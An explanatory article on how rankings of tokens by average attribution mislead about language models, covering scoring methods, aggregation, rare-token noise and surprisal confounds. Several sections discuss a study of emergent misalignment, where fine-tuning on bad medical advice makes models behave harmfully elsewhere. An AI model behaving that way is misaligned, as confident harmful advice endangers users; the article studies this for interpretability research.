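# Token Rankings by Average Attribution and Hand-Picked Examples: How They Mislead About Language Models, and How to Check Them

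## What is a ranking of tokens by average attribution?

A ranking of tokens by average attribution lists the tokens, or pieces of text, that contributed most to a language model's output across a large collection of texts, according to some scoring method. To make one, a researcher scores every token in every text for its contribution to a chosen output, averages the scores each token received, and lists the tokens with the highest averages, usually next to a few quoted passages. Researchers use these rankings to see what a classifier has learned, to look for biases and, more recently, to find which words in a training set change a model's behaviour. The rankings take seconds to read, but they are easy to misinterpret because a token can reach the top for reasons that have little to do with the model.

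### Tokens and occurrences

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. The model then gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries and Gemma's has 256,000, according to *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025). The entries include words and word fragments from many languages, bits of computer code, emoji and several kinds of blank space.

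A token is a vocabulary entry, so it can appear in a corpus thousands of times or not at all. Each appearance, at one place in one text, is an occurrence. Attribution methods score occurrences, so ranking tokens requires combining the scores of each token's occurrences. Papers use different terms for these. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) calls the vocabulary entry a "word" and uses "token" for a word paired with its position, which is an occurrence.

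### Scoring one occurrence

An attribution score is a number, calculated by a stated method, for how much one occurrence of a token contributed to one output of the model. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the unfinished sentence "Can you stop the dog from", which the model GPT-2 continues with "barking". In this example, each of the six words is treated as one token, and "barking" is the output to explain.

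Deletion, also called ablation, occlusion or erasure, is the most direct method. A token's score is the model's output on the full sentence minus its output without that token. Suppose the model gives "barking" a probability of 0.20 after the full sentence and 0.02 without "dog". The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −1.61 and −3.91, so "dog" scores 2.30. If removing "Can" instead raises the probability to 0.22, then "Can" scores −0.10, because its presence made "barking" slightly less likely. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) also defines influence as the effect of removal on the generated text.

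Removal can leave an unnatural sentence, so Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, recommend substituting a natural alternative, called a baseline, such as another city for a city or another first name for a first name. The score then measures the effect of "dog" relative to "child", for example, instead of relative to no word.

Deletion requires a new run of the model for every token, which takes a lot of compute over a corpus. Gradient times input is an estimate that takes less. Each token enters the model as an embedding, a long list of numbers, and each number's gradient is the rate at which the output would change if that number changed slightly. Multiplying each number in the embedding of "dog" by its gradient and adding the products gives an estimate of how far the output would fall if the whole embedding were set to zero. One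 backward pass through the network is enough to score all six tokens.

The estimate is only local, though. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the counterexample of a function that equals x until x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. On language models, Yin and Neubig found that the method usually gives its top score to the token just before the prediction. Here that token is "from", which explains why an "-ing" form must follow but not why it is "barking" rather than "walking".

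Integrated gradients is the repair that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed. It collects the gradient at every point on a straight line from a baseline input x′ (for text, often an all-zero embedding) to the real input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the flat-topped example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in output. The scores always add up to this change, f(x) − f(x′). This property is called completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. If the model's raw score for "barking" is 9 on the sentence and 2 on the baseline, the six tokens' scores add up to 7.

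In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 per cent of its correct value. But in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) found a median gap of 47 per cent at 200 steps in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks.

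Completeness also determines only the sum of the scores, so methods can divide it differently. For example, if a function returns the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs are 1 and 3 with a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input. Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added, give each input half. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them is "somewhat subjective".

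The model computes attention weights every time it runs, so obtaining them takes no extra computation. In each layer, several components called heads mix information from the current and earlier positions, each using its own set of weights, which sum to one. For the prediction of "barking", each head therefore has six weights, which measure how much it draws from each position at one stage of the computation. The weights are never negative, and they don't show how the model then uses the information. Heads also differ a great deal. For a question about an American football game, Cohen-Wang and colleagues show one head giving weight to the field-goal distances that the answer mentions, and two others giving weight to passages with no visible connection to the answer. A plain average treats all heads equally, and the researchers consider such averages unreliable. Their own method uses deletion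 experiments to learn how much each head should count.

The last kind of score compares two models on the same text. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which further training on narrow, flawed data (here, bad medical advice) makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. For each of 409,330 token occurrences in the training answers, it subtracted the token's log-probability under the original model from its log-probability under the further-trained model. If training raises the probability of "barking" from 0.20 to 0.40 in its context, "barking" scores 0.69. This method scores the output token itself, while the other methods score the tokens leading up to it. The score measures how far training pushed the model towards that token. Masud and Parvez point out that it does not measure what would have happened if the token had been missing from training.

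Whichever method a researcher picks, they must also choose how to measure the output. Over 120 questions, Nguyen measured the same generated tokens by their logit (the raw number before the model converts it to a probability), their probability and their log probability, and ranked the prompt's tokens under each measure. The correlations between pairs of rankings ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order.

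A ranking also depends on which tokens can receive a score. When a model translates "The dog is black" into French, it predicts "noir" partly from the French words it has already written and partly from "black", which supplies the meaning. In Nguyen's question-answering test, the model's own earlier output received 29 per cent of the attribution and the question received 25 per cent, so those scores don't describe the prompt alone.

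### From scores to a list

Suppose a token occurs n times in the corpus, with scores a₁ to aₙ. There are three common ways to turn these into one number:

- The mean per occurrence, (a₁ + … + aₙ)/n, is the token's average attribution.
- The total over the corpus, a₁ + … + aₙ, is the mean multiplied by n.
- The count of appearances among high scorers is the number of occurrences whose score passes a threshold.

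Mor and colleagues score each occurrence of a word by how reliably a classifier's decision stays the same when that word is fixed and the other words change at random. They then count the occurrences that score high enough.

Choosing between the mean score, the total score and the count of scores above a threshold can reverse a ranking. Suppose token A occurs 2 times with a mean score of 0.9, B 50 times with a mean of 0.3, and C 1,000 times with a mean of 0.02. These figures determine the totals, but the counts also depend on how the scores are spread. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and that both of A's scores, 10 of B's and 5 of C's pass it.

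| Token | Occurrences | Mean | Total | Count above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2 |
| B | 50 | 0.3 | 15 | 10 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 | 5 |

The tokens rank A, B, C by mean and C, B, A by total, and B ranks first by count. The model is the same in every column. The mean is the natural choice for finding where a single appearance has the largest effect, although a mean of two scores is noisy. The total is better for finding where most of the effect in the corpus sits, but it favours common tokens.

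Real lists differ just as much. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025), a study of how language models handle literary style, uses Shapley values to rank words for genre by mean and by sum. The two top-50 lists it prints have no words in common. The list by mean starts with "brissendens, gibbon, conceited, cormoran" and continues mostly with characters' names, while the list by sum starts with "the, a, and, of, to".

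The ranking also depends on how a method treats signs. A signed score is positive when a token raises the output and negative when it lowers it, so a token's scores can cancel when averaged. A token with one score of +0.8 and one of −0.8 averages zero, the same as a token that never had any effect. Averaging absolute scores would give the first token 0.8 and the second zero, but would no longer show direction. Both conventions are in current use for changes in log-probability. Masud and Parvez rank by the signed change, while *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) takes the absolute difference. Some methods instead set every negative score to zero before adding up, which hides the cases where a token lowered the output.

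Even a signed score can be interpreted only relative to its target. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016), an early example of this practice, deleted words from film reviews and averaged the drop in the model's confidence in the correct label. The top three words for one model were "masterpiece", "sweetest" and "dreadful". Positive and negative words appear together because the target was the correct label, whether the review was favourable or unfavourable. The paper listed words with negative scores in a separate table, beside the sentences they came from. One was "skip", from a favourable review that told readers to "skip work to see it at the first opportunity".

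### How researchers present the list

Most presentations show a table or word cloud, followed by some quoted texts. Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, give a clear example from the period when such work usually studied text classifiers. They trained RoBERTa, an earlier-generation language model, to sort film reviews into positive and negative and news items into four topics. They computed gradient-based scores at an inner layer of the network, set negative values to zero and mapped the rest back to the input tokens. For each predicted class, they ranked tokens by total score rather than average, weighting each total by how rare the token was in 50,000 random Wikipedia articles, and drew the top 50 as a word cloud.

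In one highlighted snippet, "unflinchingly bleak and desperate", Hou and Castanon's method marked "bleak" and "desperate", while three older methods also marked "and". The older methods' word clouds contained some odd entries, such as "pokemon", which two of the methods placed in the top 50 for both negative and positive reviews. Hou and Castanon treat such overlap as a fault in the scoring method, which may be right. But word size in these clouds represents the weighted score, so a reader cannot tell whether "pokemon" appeared in forty reviews or two.

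Papers still use the format, but their visual encodings differ. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), which examines models that answer questions about videos, a word's size shows its frequency and its colour shows its average Shapley value, so the biggest words are just the most common. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) draws the top 20 phrases with text size scaled by both weighted score and phrase length.

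### Three claims a list may have to support

The most modest claim is that certain tokens scored highest in a particular corpus, using a particular attribution method and way of aggregating scores. Masud and Parvez report that words such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe" ranked near the top of their medical-advice data. Anyone with the data and the models can recompute that result, and it would remain true even if the scores were a poor guide to the model.

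A claim that the model relies on these tokens in general goes further. It requires an inference from one corpus to other texts, and another from a score to what would happen if the tokens changed. Arithmetic alone justifies neither inference. Mor and colleagues test the second by deleting the top-ranked words from the documents and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, suggests changing "France" to "Italy" if "France" scores high for the answer "Paris", and seeing whether the answer becomes "Rome".

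A claim about reasons concerns why the model behaves as it does. Masud and Parvez use their list and a retraining experiment to suggest that emergent misalignment may result more from how confidently the bad advice is phrased than from its medical content. They offer this as an interpretation and say that they have not demonstrated a mechanism. That caution seems right, because one set of scores will usually fit several explanations.

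For example, Miglani and colleagues asked a model about the interests of Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and computed Shapley values for the answer "golfing". "Palm Coast" scored 1.08, "lawyer" 0.76 and "Dave" 0.47. Perhaps the model associates golf with that town, or with lawyers, or with men. All three scores are positive, but the table doesn't show how the model combines them.

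## Why do tokens seen only a few times reach the top?

A ranking by average attribution treats an average of two scores the same as an average of a thousand, though the first is far less reliable. Most distinct tokens in a corpus are rare, so many of the averages are unreliable. Some of these are very high by chance, and a top-k list selects the highest.

### How far an average can stray

A token like "dog" gets different scores in different places, because it matters more in some sentences than in others and because many attribution methods add random error. Let s be the spread (the standard deviation) of one token's scores around its true mean, which is its average over an unlimited supply of similar text. The sum of n independent scores has a spread of only s√n, because deviations in opposite directions partly cancel. Dividing by n to get the average leaves a spread of s/√n, which is called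 the standard error.

With s = 1, the standard error is 1 for a token seen once, 0.1 for a token seen 100 times and 0.01 for a token seen 10,000 times. Halving the error takes four times as many occurrences.

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022), in *Summarize with Caution*, observe that many common tools rank features by their mean absolute attribution across all the training data, and argue that such averaging may not always be appropriate. In an ordinary table of data, rarity causes little trouble for these rankings because every row supplies a score for every feature, so the averages for age and income, for example, use the same number of scores. In text, "the" may have 60,000 scores and "lavender" only one.

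### Most of a vocabulary is rare

Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the first. This implies that about 1/m of the vocabulary occurs at least m times, so half of all distinct words should occur exactly once and a sixth exactly twice. Large corpora come fairly close, with 40 to 60 per cent of distinct words occurring once and another 10 to 15 per cent twice. In the Brown Corpus, a standard sample of American English, about half of the 50,000 distinct words appear only once.

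Tokenizers reduce this pattern by splitting many rare words into more common pieces, but a large vocabulary still leaves many tokens with few occurrences. Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, trained a language-model architecture on medical histories, in which each token is a code for a diagnosis, drug, test or similar entry. The vocabulary has about 153,500 codes. For one asthma task, they averaged attributions over 4,108 test patients, with at most 512 tokens each. Even if every patient had 512 tokens, each code would appear fewer than 14 times on average, and common codes account for far more than an equal share of those occurrences.

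### A ranking made of noise

Suppose no token has any real effect, and every score is a random draw with mean 0 and spread 1. Suppose also that the corpus has 10,000 tokens seen once, 1,000 seen 100 times and 100 seen 10,000 times. The highest of 10,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.85 standard errors above the mean, compared with 3.24 for 1,000 draws and 2.51 for 100.

| Occurrences per token | Number of tokens | Standard error | Expected highest average | Expected highest total |
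|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 251 |

The top 20 tokens by average were all seen only once. So were roughly the first 3,700, because about 37 per cent of the single scores exceed 0.32. These tokens make up less than 1 per cent of the text.

If we add a token with a real effect, seen 10,000 times with a true mean of 0.3, its average has a standard error of 0.01. That puts the average 30 standard errors from zero, too far to be chance. But about 38 per cent of the tokens seen only once score above 0.3, so the token ranks behind about 3,800 tokens with no effect, so far down that nobody would find it by reading the list.

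The tools that Okeson and colleagues describe take absolute values before averaging, which makes the problem slightly worse. Pure noise then averages 0.80 instead of zero, while the real token averages 0.83 and falls to about 4,300th place.

Ranking by total puts the real token first, with about 3,000 against 251 for the highest-scoring noise token. But totals favor common tokens because the noise in a total grows with √n. If the real token were missing, the top 20 by total would all come from the 100 most common tokens. *TopEx* (2023), a method for comparing models by topic, lets users choose how much frequency counts by adjusting a weight for each word. One setting adds up the word's absolute Shapley values. Another removes the effect of frequency on the expected size of a score, but how much the score varies by chance still depends on frequency.

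The example assumes that rare and common tokens have equally noisy scores and the same true mean. If the score rises with rarity, rare tokens also rank higher for a second reason, which more data would not remove.

### The winner's curse

The top estimate in a noisy ranking is probably too high, because random error probably helped put it there. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In the noise-only corpus, the top 20 tokens have an expected average score of about 3.2. If each of them appeared once in a fresh corpus, the 20 new scores would average about zero, and about half would be negative.

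The winner's curse also affects tokens with real effects. If 1,000 tokens are each seen 100 times and each has a true mean of 0.3, the highest average among them should be about 0.62, roughly twice the true mean. Their ranking reflects only chance, because their true means are equal. A researcher who reports the top token's average as the size of its effect will overstate it, even if the effect is real. Scoring the chosen tokens again on texts that weren't used to choose them gives a fairer estimate.

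### What averaging does to real lists

Mor and colleagues define the average as the share of a word's occurrences that pass the threshold, so a word that appears once and passes gets the maximum score of 1. For home and kitchen product reviews that a classifier labelled as spam, the list ranked by average begins "castle, boys, visited, wars, kumar", while the list ranked by count begins "great, love, best, good, and".

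Pass-or-fail scoring also creates ties. If noise alone pushes 10 per cent of occurrences over the threshold, 1,000 out of 10,000 words seen once will have a perfect score. The top 20 then depends on how the software breaks ties, perhaps alphabetically.

Mor and colleagues replaced the average with their own score. With the setting they used, it doubles a word's share of all the passing occurrences in the corpus and subtracts its share of all the failing ones. A word seen once has only a tiny share of the passing occurrences, so it can't reach the top. A common word such as "my" has many lucky passes, which raise its score, but its many failures lower it. For the same reviews, the new ranking begins "great, love, best, excellent, perfect".

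Averaging is still defensible. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, wanted to fix the ranking by total used in LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour on altered copies of a text. LIME ranks words overall by the square root of their summed absolute scores, which they expected to favour words such as "the" and "and". They tested this ranking and one by average score on 3,000 short reviews and about 20,000 newsgroup posts, deleting words from each test document in ranked order. Deleting words by LIME's ranking lowered the classifiers' confidence only slightly more than deleting random words, while deleting them by average score lowered it much more.

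Mor and colleagues found the reverse, that averaging did worst of the methods they compared. A difference between the two tests probably explains much of the conflict. Mor and colleagues delete one fixed list of 20 words from all documents, so a word that occurs in a single review can change only that review out of thousands. This would count against a rare word even if its effect were large and real. Van der Linden and colleagues delete some words from every document, so rare words can affect the result. But they also computed the rankings on the documents they used for the test. For a word seen once, the overall average is its LIME score in that one document, and deleting it there checks whether LIME explained that document well. Their result is good evidence against ranking by total, but weaker evidence that a rare word's average would hold in other texts.

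### A penalty for rarity

Wang, Sridhar and colleagues encountered this problem in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2022). They were building an automatic search for shortcuts, which are tokens that influence a classifier despite being irrelevant to its task, such as a director's name in a film review. Their method extracts the tokens that most influence the model's decisions, compares the model's predictions across several corpora to separate "genuine" tokens from "spurious" ones, and then checks the suspected spurious tokens by altering them with the help of outside knowledge.

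In the first step, they noticed that some very rare tokens "accidentally" scored high. Their remedy was to subtract a penalty from each token's score:

penalty = λ / log(1 + c)

Here c is the token's count and λ is a number the researcher chooses. With natural logarithms and λ = 4, a token seen once loses 5.77, a token seen 100 times loses 0.87 and a token seen 10,000 times loses 0.43.

In the noise example, this puts the real token first. Its score drops only from 0.30 to −0.13, while the highest score among tokens seen once drops from 3.85 to −1.92. But with λ = 1, about 500 of the tokens seen once would still rank above the real token.

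A large λ causes the opposite error. If we add a second real token, seen 100 times, its true mean of 0.8 is eight standard errors from zero. With λ = 4, its score is about −0.07, and the two real tokens take the top two places. With λ = 10, its score is about −1.37, below all 100 common tokens that have no effect. As λ grows, the ranking turns into a list of the most frequent tokens.

The penalty also shrinks too slowly as a token's count grows. Between 100 and 10,000 occurrences, the standard error falls to a tenth, but the penalty falls only by half. And because the penalty is subtracted from the score, its effect depends on the scale of the scores, so a value of λ that suits one attribution method may be far too strong or too weak for another.

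Wang and colleagues describe their method as not very sensitive to λ, but their top-50 lists for λ = 4 and λ = 10 share only 56 per cent of their tokens, so 22 of the 50 differ. The later steps may well discard many of these tokens, but the choice of λ still matters a great deal to anyone who reads the first list as a description of the model.

The paper also gives two versions of the score that the penalty adjusts. The printed formula divides a token's summed scores by the number of positions in the corpus, which is the same for every token, so it ranks tokens by total. The pseudocode divides by the number of times the token occurs, which gives a true average. The real token with a mean of 0.3 ranks first by total and about 3,800th by average. The penalty suggests that the researchers used averages, because rare tokens don't rise to the top of a ranking by total. If so, someone who rebuilt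 the method from the printed formula would get a different list.

Chance is a particular danger in a search for shortcuts. A shortcut should score high in one corpus and lower in others, where the accidental link between the word and the label is missing. A rare token that scores high once by chance shows the same pattern. Keeping only the tokens that score high in every corpus removes such false findings, but a researcher looking for shortcuts keeps the tokens whose scores drop in other corpora, and these can include false findings.

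### Minimum counts

The most common remedy is to ignore every token seen fewer than m times. This removes the worst cases and discards little of the corpus, but the remaining averages are still not equally reliable.

Under Zipf's law, a cut-off of m occurrences keeps about 1/m of the vocabulary. Half of those tokens have counts between m and 2m, so the tokens with the noisiest averages are also the most numerous. The table below shows the effect of four cut-offs on a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that follows Zipf's law, where every score is again noise with spread 1. The last column gives the expected number of noise tokens ranked above a common token with a true mean of 0.3.

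| Minimum count | Tokens left | Expected highest noise average | Noise tokens above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no cut-off) | 50,000 | 4.1 | about 15,900 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 1.0 | about 440 |
| 30 | 1,667 | 0.5 | about 27 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.25 | fewer than 1 |

A cut-off of 10 removes nine-tenths of the vocabulary but still leaves the real token outside the top 400. A cut-off of 100 brings it to the top, but only because the effect is as large as 0.3. An effect of 0.1 would need a higher cut-off. No single cut-off is safe for every corpus, because the right one depends on the spread of the scores, the size of the effect and the number of tokens being ranked.

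A high cut-off can also exclude tokens whose averages are clearly different from zero. A token seen 40 times with an average of 2 is more than 12 standard errors from zero, but a minimum count of 100 would exclude it. If the purpose is to find rare triggers, such as an unusual phrase that makes a model misbehave, the excluded tokens may be the interesting ones. Shrinkage and significance tests both avoid excluding tokens by count alone. Shrinkage pulls each average towards the overall mean, with noisier averages pulled further.

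Published cut-offs are often low. Mor and colleagues tried a minimum of five occurrences as a "quick fix" for averaging. If noise pushes 10 per cent of occurrences over their threshold, then among 1,000 words seen five times, eight or nine will exceed it at least three times. Each will rank above a word seen 1,000 times that exceeds it half the time. They also describe the minimum as applying to the training documents, but they computed the averages on the test documents, so a word could meet the minimum and still have only one score in its average.

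Guo, Hu and Yang (2023) show in *Predict the Future from the Past?* how a later step can bring back the bias towards rare tokens. They adapted the method of Wang and colleagues to posts from StockTwits, a social network for investors, to help sentiment classifiers cope with changing markets. They scored each occurrence of a token by multiplying its attention weight by the probability of the predicted label, then averaged the scores by month, ignoring tokens seen fewer than ten times in a month. They labelled the 250 tokens whose monthly averages varied most over 18 months as spurious and masked them.

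Even if a token's importance never changes, its monthly average attribution will vary by about s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of its individual attributions and n is the number of times it appears that month. That is 0.32s for a token seen ten times a month and 0.032s for one seen 1,000 times. Choosing the most variable tokens therefore favours tokens that barely met the minimum count, unless the real changes in importance are much larger than this noise.

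The masking lowered performance on the following month's posts. Guo and colleagues measured this with F1, a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. F1 fell from 78.07 to 75.87 for BERT, from 80.25 to 79.14 for RoBERTa and from 75.44 to 74.49 for FinBERT. The gap between the current month and the next, which the masking was supposed to narrow, grew slightly for all three. We would expect this if many of the 250 tokens had reached the top by chance, but it doesn't prove that they did. Guo and colleagues suggest that retraining on altered text itself lowers performance. Masking 250 random tokens of similar frequency would help distinguish these explanations.

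Du and colleagues use a gentler version of the cut-off, which multiplies each average by a factor that depends on the count n:

adjusted score = average × max(0, 1 − k/n)

With k = 30, a token seen 30 times or fewer scores zero, a token seen 60 times keeps half its average, and a token seen 300 times keeps nine-tenths. The noise in the adjusted score is (s/√n)(1 − k/n), which is largest at n = 3k, so the adjustment most favours tokens seen about 90 times, whose noise is 0.07s. This is better than a plain minimum of 30, which most favours tokens seen 30 times, whose noise is 0.18s. But 0.07s is still almost four times the noise of a token seen 3,000 times, so a smaller bias remains, now towards tokens seen about 90 times.

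Many of the top entries in Du and colleagues' asthma ranking are plausible, such as codes for persistent asthma and for albuterol inhalers, and two other kinds of model gave similar top entries. That agreement makes those entries more credible, but it offers less support for the odder ones lower down, where a count just above the minimum might fully explain the ranking.

The minimum count can decide which tokens appear in the list, so a paper should state the minimum and the corpus in which the tokens were counted. It should also show the list at several minimums, such as 10, 30, 100 and 300. A token that stays near the top at all of them probably did not get there because of a small sample. A token that disappears when the minimum rises from 30 to 40 occurred only 30 to 39 times, and readers should know that before basing a theory on it.

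The minimum should apply to documents as well as occurrences. The formula s/√n assumes independent scores, but the scores for 200 appearances of a character's name in one novel are far from independent. That may be why names filled so much of the by-mean list in the study of literary style, and a minimum number of occurrences might not have removed them.

The easiest improvement is to print the counts. Du and colleagues do this in a chart for a blood-test prediction task, which shows each token's number of occurrences beside its median score and a bar covering the middle 68 per cent of its scores. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, half the length of the bar is about one standard deviation, s. A token with a bar from −0.1 to 0.3 and 400 occurrences has a standard error of about 0.2/√400, or 0.01, so its average of about 0.1 is roughly ten standard errors above zero. With four occurrences,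 the standard error would be 0.1, as large as the average.

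## What if the score itself depends on how common a token is?

A larger corpus reduces the noise in a token's average score but doesn't remove a built-in link between score and rarity. If a scoring method adds 0.5 to the score of every occurrence of an uncommon token, whatever the token means, the token's average will be too high by roughly 0.5 after a hundred occurrences and almost exactly 0.5 after ten million. More text therefore makes the misleading ranking more stable. Minimum counts and standard errors don't help either, because they address the precision of the average, not what it reflects.

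In their study of emergent misalignment, Masud and Parvez used a score that is strongly linked to token rarity. They tested whether this link explained their main finding and got different results in two models.

### A ceiling on the score

In Masud and Parvez's study, a token's score is its rise in log-probability during fine-tuning, the further training on bad medical advice. If fine-tuning takes the token's probability from p₀ to p₁, then

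score = ln p₁ − ln p₀

A probability can't exceed 1, so ln p₁ can't exceed 0, and the score can't exceed −ln p₀, the token's starting surprisal. A token that starts at a probability of 0.9 can score at most 0.105, while one that starts at 0.01 can score up to 4.61.

Rarity also affects the score well below the ceiling. The same change in a token's logit, the raw number behind its probability, changes its log-probability more when the token is unlikely. The last column below shows the score when fine-tuning raises a token's logit by 1 and leaves all the others unchanged.

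| Starting probability | Highest possible score | Score after a logit rise of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.98 |

The same push gives the least likely token a score 15 times that of the most likely one. Masud and Parvez also computed a "local" score from only a quarter of the fine-tuning update, and its ranking agreed well with the main one (a correlation of 0.81). But the local score favours unlikely tokens in the same way, so the agreement doesn't address that bias.

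In Llama, one of the two model families studied, the correlation between score and starting surprisal was 0.68. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the score equals starting surprisal minus final surprisal. If those were two unrelated numbers with the same spread, their difference would still correlate with the first at about 0.7. Real starting and final surprisals are surely related, so arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning probably also reduces large surprisals most, because they have the most room to fall. Either way, we learn little from the correlation about bad medical advice in particular.

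Masud and Parvez use surprisal as their measure of rarity. Rare tokens do tend to have higher surprisal, but the two can differ. The second half of a rare drug's name is uncommon in the corpus but easy to predict once the first half has appeared, and a common word like "not" can be very surprising in some contexts.

### Base rates and enrichment

To find out what kind of language fine-tuning had promoted, Masud and Parvez sorted the tokens into four groups: medical terms, function words (such as "the"), "register" words that express assurance or generality (such as "completely", "safe" and "usually"), and everything else.

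Counting how many of each group's members score high would mostly show which group is biggest. Suppose a corpus has 400,000 token occurrences and we count the top 1 per cent, or 4,000, as high-scoring. If "the" occurs 20,000 times and is no more likely than average to score high, about 200 of its occurrences will do so. If "perfectly" occurs 100 times and 20 of those score high, the count ranks "the" far above "perfectly", even though each occurrence of "perfectly" is 20 times as likely to score high.

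Enrichment corrects for this by dividing a token's share of the high scorers by its share of the whole corpus (its base rate). "The" makes up 5 per cent of both, so its enrichment is 1. "Perfectly" makes up 0.5 per cent of the high scorers and 0.025 per cent of the corpus, so its enrichment is 20. The measure works better for large categories than for single rare tokens, where it is very noisy. A token that occurs only once has an enrichment of 100 if it lands in the top 1 per cent.

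In Llama, register words made up 5.3 per cent of the corpus but 12.9 per cent of the total score within the top 1 per cent of tokens, or 2.4 times their share of the corpus. Medical terms made up 2.9 per cent of the corpus but only 0.44 per cent of that score, which is 6.6 times smaller than their share of the corpus. In Qwen, the other model family, register words' share of the score was 2.6 times their share of the corpus, while medical terms' share was 5.1 times smaller. Fine-tuning seems to have taught both models a confident manner more than medical errors.

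But enrichment corrects only for how common a category is, not for how surprising its members are. Suppose that every token in the top 1 per cent comes from the most surprising fifth of the corpus, which is plausible given the ceiling. Then 5 per cent of the tokens in that fifth reach the top. If 48 per cent of register words fall in that fifth, and they reach the top at the same rate as the other tokens there, then 2.4 per cent of register words reach the top, compared with 1 per cent of all tokens. Their enrichment is therefore 2.4, the figure for Llama, even though their meaning had no effect.

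### Comparing equally surprising tokens

The usual remedy is stratification, which compares tokens only with others of similar surprisal. Masud and Parvez divided the corpus into five equal groups by starting surprisal and calculated how enriched register words were in the top 1 per cent of each group. They also repeated the Llama analysis with two adjusted scores.

| Score | Least surprising fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Most surprising fifth | Median |
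|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, raw | 1.76 | 1.03 | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.02 | 1.86 |
| Llama, residualised | 1.76 | 1.07 | 1.88 | 2.33 | 1.99 | 1.88 |
| Llama, centred | 1.14 | 0.84 | 1.49 | 2.02 | 2.01 | 1.49 |
| Qwen, raw | 1.10 | 0.78 | 1.07 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.10 |

Each fifth of the Llama corpus has about 82,000 tokens, so its top 1 per cent has about 820. If register words make up 5.3 per cent of every fifth, about 43 of those 820 would be register words by chance, with a standard error of 6 or 7 (about 0.15 on the enrichment scale). The 1.03 in Llama's second fifth is therefore consistent with no effect, while the other four raw figures are at least five standard errors above 1. The true uncertainty is larger, because words in the same answer are not independent and the share of register words probably differs between fifths.

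Residualising means removing from each score the part that surprisal predicts. Masud and Parvez split the corpus into tenths by surprisal, then subtracted the tenth's mean from each score and divided by the tenth's standard deviation. The results hardly changed, but this adjustment couldn't have changed them much, because each fifth contains exactly two of those tenths and the order of tokens within a tenth stays the same. So the second row of the table adds little to the first.

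Centring the scores makes a larger difference. It subtracts each answer's average score from the scores of its tokens, in case fine-tuning made some whole answers more likely. This lowered the median enrichment in Llama from 1.86 to 1.49, which suggests that some of the enrichment came from register words appearing in answers that had become more likely as a whole.

Masud and Parvez conclude that rarity can't explain the Llama result but largely explains the Qwen result, where the median enrichment is only 1.10 and falls to 0.77 after centring. That seems broadly right, but the medians exaggerate the difference between the two models because they give equal weight to fifths in which scores can barely vary. In Qwen's two most surprising fifths, where the ceiling leaves room for large scores, the raw enrichment is still 1.59.

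Stratification also controls least well in those two fifths. The most surprising fifth has no upper limit on surprise, so it might contain one token that began at a probability of 5 per cent and another that began at one in 100,000. Their ceilings are 3.0 and 11.5. If register words tend to be among the more surprising tokens in that fifth, rarity could still account for some of their enrichment in both Llama and Qwen.

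A finer control is to match each occurrence of a register word with several other tokens that have nearly the same surprisal, from the same answer if possible. A "perfectly" with a surprisal of 6.1 might get five matches between 6.0 and 6.2. If 3 per cent of register words and 2 per cent of their matches pass a fixed score threshold, register words are 1.5 times as likely to pass as similarly surprising tokens. Some occurrences will have no good match, so the result will not apply to them.

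### Who chose the words?

Controlling for rarity can't fix a category that the researcher chose by looking at the results. If someone picks words that seem to share a theme from the top of a ranking and then measures their enrichment, it will almost certainly exceed 1. It may well exceed 1 among equally surprising tokens too, because the chosen words already had high scores.

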